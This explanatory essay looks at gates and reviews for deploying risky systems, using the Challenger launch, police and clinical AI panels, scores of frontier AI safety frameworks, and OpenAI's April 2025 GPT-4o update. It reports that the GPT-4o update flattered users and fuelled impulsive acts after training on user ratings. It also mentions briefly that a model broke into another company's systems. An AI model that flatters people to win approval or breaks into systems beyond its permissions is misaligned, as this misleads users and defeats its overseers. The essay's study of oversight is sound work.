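A more direct test is to count what reviewers decide. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* reports that reviewers at a large health system had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy, across nine applications. "Retirement" means removing a tool that staff no longer need, not withdrawing one that performs badly. So the count includes only one case where a tool wasn't deployed, and it doesn't show how many of the ten deployments the review changed.

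The changes a gate prompts can matter more than its refusals. In England, the *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes an AI chatbot for non-emergency calls. Panel members worried that callers would mistake it for a person, and about callers who had trouble with the language or needed the emergency line. The police added a notice that the caller was talking to a machine, and a way to reach a human instead. The panel also examined an algorithm meant to predict which stalking cases would lead to serious harm. Concerned about false positives and false negatives, it asked the developers to do more work and come back.

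The panel got these results although it can only advise. The chief constable or the elected police commissioner decides whether a project proceeds, as Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) explain in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*. They interviewed 26 people and concluded that such a panel can improve police AI if it has a clear role and visible support from senior leaders. But Oswald chairs the panel, and the account of the chatbot comes from the panel, so both sources have reason to see its influence favourably.

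A refusal rate alone is weak evidence of how strict a review body is, as two examples from outside AI show. *Common issues raised during the quality assurance process of WHO guidelines* reports that the World Health Organization committee that checks medical guidelines before publication turned down 32% of 88 final guidelines at first submission between 2014 and 2017, and attached conditions to another 42%. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* reports that the committee rejected none of 138 applications over five years but gave 43% only provisional approval, with recommendations for strengthening the study. The WHO committee may have refused more because it is stricter or because it received worse drafts.

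OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest training run in August 2026 is a clear case of a frontier developer delaying work over risk. But it came after a model had broken into another company's systems, so it is also evidence that earlier controls had missed something.

### Scoring the frontier safety frameworks

Outsiders can rarely watch a company use its gates, but they can read its policy. In December 2025, researchers published scores for the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with 0% meaning that the framework didn't mention the practice. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

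Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The table shows the five companies that also appear in the Future of Life Institute's newer *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Company | Total, 2025 | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance | Framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | B- |
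| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | C |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | D |

The weakest area was analysing and evaluating risks, which includes setting a risk tolerance and measurable thresholds. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored only 39% in this area, compared with 75% for governance. No company scored above 10% for looking for kinds of risk that nobody had identified.

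The totals are low partly because the standard is demanding, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop these practices. But the same imaginary company would have scored 54% overall, three times the median, without inventing anything.

These scores rate companies' written policies, not their conduct. A company may be more careful than its policy requires, or may ignore the policy. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing its evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. The researchers also judged whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could get credit for a threshold set so high that no model would reach it. The group that produced the scores had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

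For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence available by June 3. The evidence included benchmark results, known incidents and companies' answers to a survey, so the index covers conduct better than the 2025 scores do. It still relies mainly on what companies choose to publish, and four of the nine didn't answer the survey. Of the nine companies, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had no framework.

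The experts mostly criticized the gates. Few thresholds were numerical, and OpenAI's leaders could override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. Anthropic did so by rewriting its policy that February. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frameworks differ in how often companies test their models and whether they would delete a dangerous model's weights or only pause its development.

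### The Challenger launch

Every NASA space shuttle flight had to pass a gate at which contractors and several levels of managers certified that the shuttle was ready. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was much colder than for any previous launch, and they feared the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints and let hot gas through. They recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature at the coldest launch so far.

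NASA managers on the conference call disputed this. Gas had also leaked past a seal at 75°F, so they didn't accept that cold was the cause. One of them asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and the most senior told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They then overruled the engineers and withdrew the recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

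One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that they had in effect been asked to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe. In a normal review, they would have had to prove that it was safe. The officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument.

The engineers' case looked weak, as the managers said, but it was stronger than it looked. The discussion centred on flights with damaged seals, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The flights without damage were just as informative. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights and found heat damage to these seals on seven. The damage occurred on all four flights with joints colder than 65°F and on three of the 19 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights having damage was about 0.4%. This figure slightly overstates the evidence because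 the 65°F cut-off was chosen afterwards, but an evidence package covering all 23 flights would have been hard to dismiss.

In 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan published a long study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. She concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. She attributed the decision to a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers first found damage to an O-ring in 1981, although the design didn't allow for any. They analysed it, concluded that there was enough margin, and classed it as an acceptable risk. The shuttle kept coming back safely, so that amount of damage came to seem normal. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted, so nobody ever made one large decision to fly with faulty seals.

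If Vaughan is right, stricter paperwork requirements wouldn't have helped, because each step already had its analysis and signatures. Comparing the damage with the original design would have helped more. The hospital in the earlier example should likewise compare each update of its sepsis alert with the version it first approved.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

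OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update came to be released. Before a release, the company ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and safety tests that could block a launch. Experienced staff also talked to the model in "vibe checks", and a small share of users tried it in an A/B test. The automated tests looked good and the users liked the new version, but some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

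OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that counted towards the launch decision, although its own rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The company therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few people's unease, and it later said that launching was "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI then changed its launch criteria so that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a launch, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. The company also promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try updates early, and announce even subtle updates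 along with their known limitations.

### Who has to prove what

The two cases are very different in scale, but in both the burden of proof was reversed, and the launch went ahead unless somebody could show that it shouldn't. This reversal is easy to miss because the gate still exists and people still present evidence at it. Early doubts are often vague, so a rule that only a proven danger can stop a launch tends to exclude the earliest warnings.

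The obvious remedy is to hold a project by default until the team shows that it meets the criteria. A serious objection from a qualified tester would also hold it until the team answered. This would delay some sound releases, since many vague doubts turn out to be wrong. Suppose a company releases 20 updates a year, testers object to four, and each objection means a three-day hold. If one of those four updates is bad, the company has accepted 12 days of delay to avoid one bad release. That seems worthwhile for a product with hundreds of millions of users. For a security fix, three days could be too long, and the company might need a faster review.

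OpenAI's new criteria move in this direction, but a promise to listen to testers isn't evidence that the company does so when a launch date is close. NASA's experience is discouraging. It reorganised its safety oversight after Challenger, yet in 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia after a piece of foam damaged the wing at launch. Investigators found that engineers who worried about the foam had to prove that there was a danger, as engineers had before Challenger.

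### Schedule pressure and gates with teeth

NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985 and wanted to reach 24 a year by 1990. It had already postponed this Challenger launch several times. Vaughan thought schedule pressure still played a part, but that it had become so much a part of how people worked that nobody needed to give an improper order.

Pressure can also lead AI developers to make a decision before they have the evidence. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI completed external testing only after a period of broad internal use. The results could still affect the public release, but they came too late for the gate on internal use. The institute recommends completing these evaluations before broad internal use.

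In 2008, Cooper proposed "gates with teeth", where gatekeepers actually stop weak projects and take back their money and staff. He also proposed clearly defined gatekeepers and rules for how they should behave. In the 2012 survey, the best performers followed some mundane rules, such as holding gate meetings even when one gatekeeper was busy and expecting gatekeepers to have read the material. At one medical equipment company, the team cut its documents from 90 pages to fewer than five so that the meeting could be spent on the decision.

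The survey offers some support for giving gatekeepers the authority to stop a project, since 85% of the best performers had designated gatekeepers, compared with 71% of all businesses. But that gap is modest, and it doesn't separate the effect of this authority from everything else that good companies do. Authority also wasn't enough in either of the two failures. NASA and OpenAI both had people with full authority to stop the launch, but those people either didn't hear the warning or didn't think it was strong enough.

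Gatekeepers' enforcement power is more useful when it includes options milder than cancellation. A fixed-length hold or a release to 1% of users, for example, is easier to impose on a popular project. It also helps to announce a release date only after the gate review, so that gatekeepers can say no without embarrassing the chief executive.

### Criteria that move

A team that can't meet a criterion may try to change it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the cyberattack thresholds, and in August xAI published its final framework without them. xAI may have had other reasons for removing the thresholds, but outsiders could no longer use them to ask why the model was on the market.

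The usual remedy is to set the criteria in advance. In Cooper and Edgett's survey, written criteria separated the best and worst performers more clearly than almost any other practice. The survey didn't cover how often companies later changed their criteria.

The Challenger case complicates this advice. NASA managers objected, among other things, that Thiokol was trying to introduce a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. That objection is sensible as a general principle, but here it contributed to the deaths of seven people. OpenAI's criteria had a similar gap, because a model could pass all of them and still be sycophantic.

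Gatekeepers should therefore be free to hold a project because of a danger the criteria don't cover, as long as they record the reason. But they should need outside approval to loosen a criterion so that a project can pass, and they should keep the result under the original criterion on record. The chair in the earlier sepsis example was right not to set a stricter target merely because a result looked disappointing, but would have been wrong to ignore a newly discovered way the alert could harm patients.

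### Waivers that become routine

After finding serious damage to a booster seal in 1985, NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launches, so somebody had to resolve or waive it before each flight. A manager then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons could become similarly ineffective if officials often used their power to waive it.

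The earlier flights were weak evidence of safety, though each safe one made the next waiver look more reasonable. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which by the rule of three is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight. None of those flights had taken place in such cold weather.

One remedy, described earlier, is to let approvals expire. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, a proposal for AI in hospitals, also recommends that at least one named person or body outside the team running the system be able to start a review. A patients' group or a clinical safety office could then reopen a question the team has stopped asking.

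Expiry alone might just lead to another routine signature every six months. An organisation could add a limit, so that after two waivers of the same condition it must either fix the problem or openly abolish the condition. This would have forced NASA to decide whether it really needed sound seals to fly. The hospital proposal includes no trial results, and a limit on waivers could backfire if managers responded by writing weaker conditions.

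### Reviewers who share their evidence

Adding reviewers to a gate helps less when they miss the same faults, as can also happen with the layers of safeguards described earlier. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4% of these faults (0.20 × 0.20). But if both rely on the same test, and that test fails to reveal 20% of the faults, both miss the full 20%.

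Most real cases fall somewhere between these two. If *r* is the correlation between the reviewers' misses, the share of faults that gets past both is

0.04 + 0.16*r*.

With a correlation of 0.5, 12% get through, compared with 4% when the reviews are independent. A third reviewer would reduce the share to 0.8% if all three were independent, but would leave it at 20% if all three read the same test report.

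Adding a second test, even a less accurate one, can catch many more faults than having another expert study the original results, however clever that expert is. If the original test misses 20% of faults and the second misses 30%, together they miss 6%, provided the two are independent.

OpenAI tested a GPT-4o update partly with the same kind of evidence it had used to train it. The training used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other signals, which probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test then measured, among other things, how users rated the model. A model that had learned to please people was likely to do well on that measure, so the result added little independent evidence. The expert testers used different evidence, which was a good reason to give their doubts more weight.

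The assessments of frontier frameworks overlap in a similar way. For its 2026 grades, the Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators and some of its evidence from the group that produced the 2025 scores. Both assessments found weak thresholds. The institute's experts did their own grading, but the two findings are not fully independent.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* points out that expert reviewers may also share methodological biases, or approve a familiar method that doesn't suit the problem. It argues that organisations should evaluate their human oversight too. One way is to plant known faults in some evidence packages and see who finds them. If two reviewers each miss 20% of 50 planted faults, about two faults should get past both reviewers when they are independent, and about ten when they depend on the same evidence.
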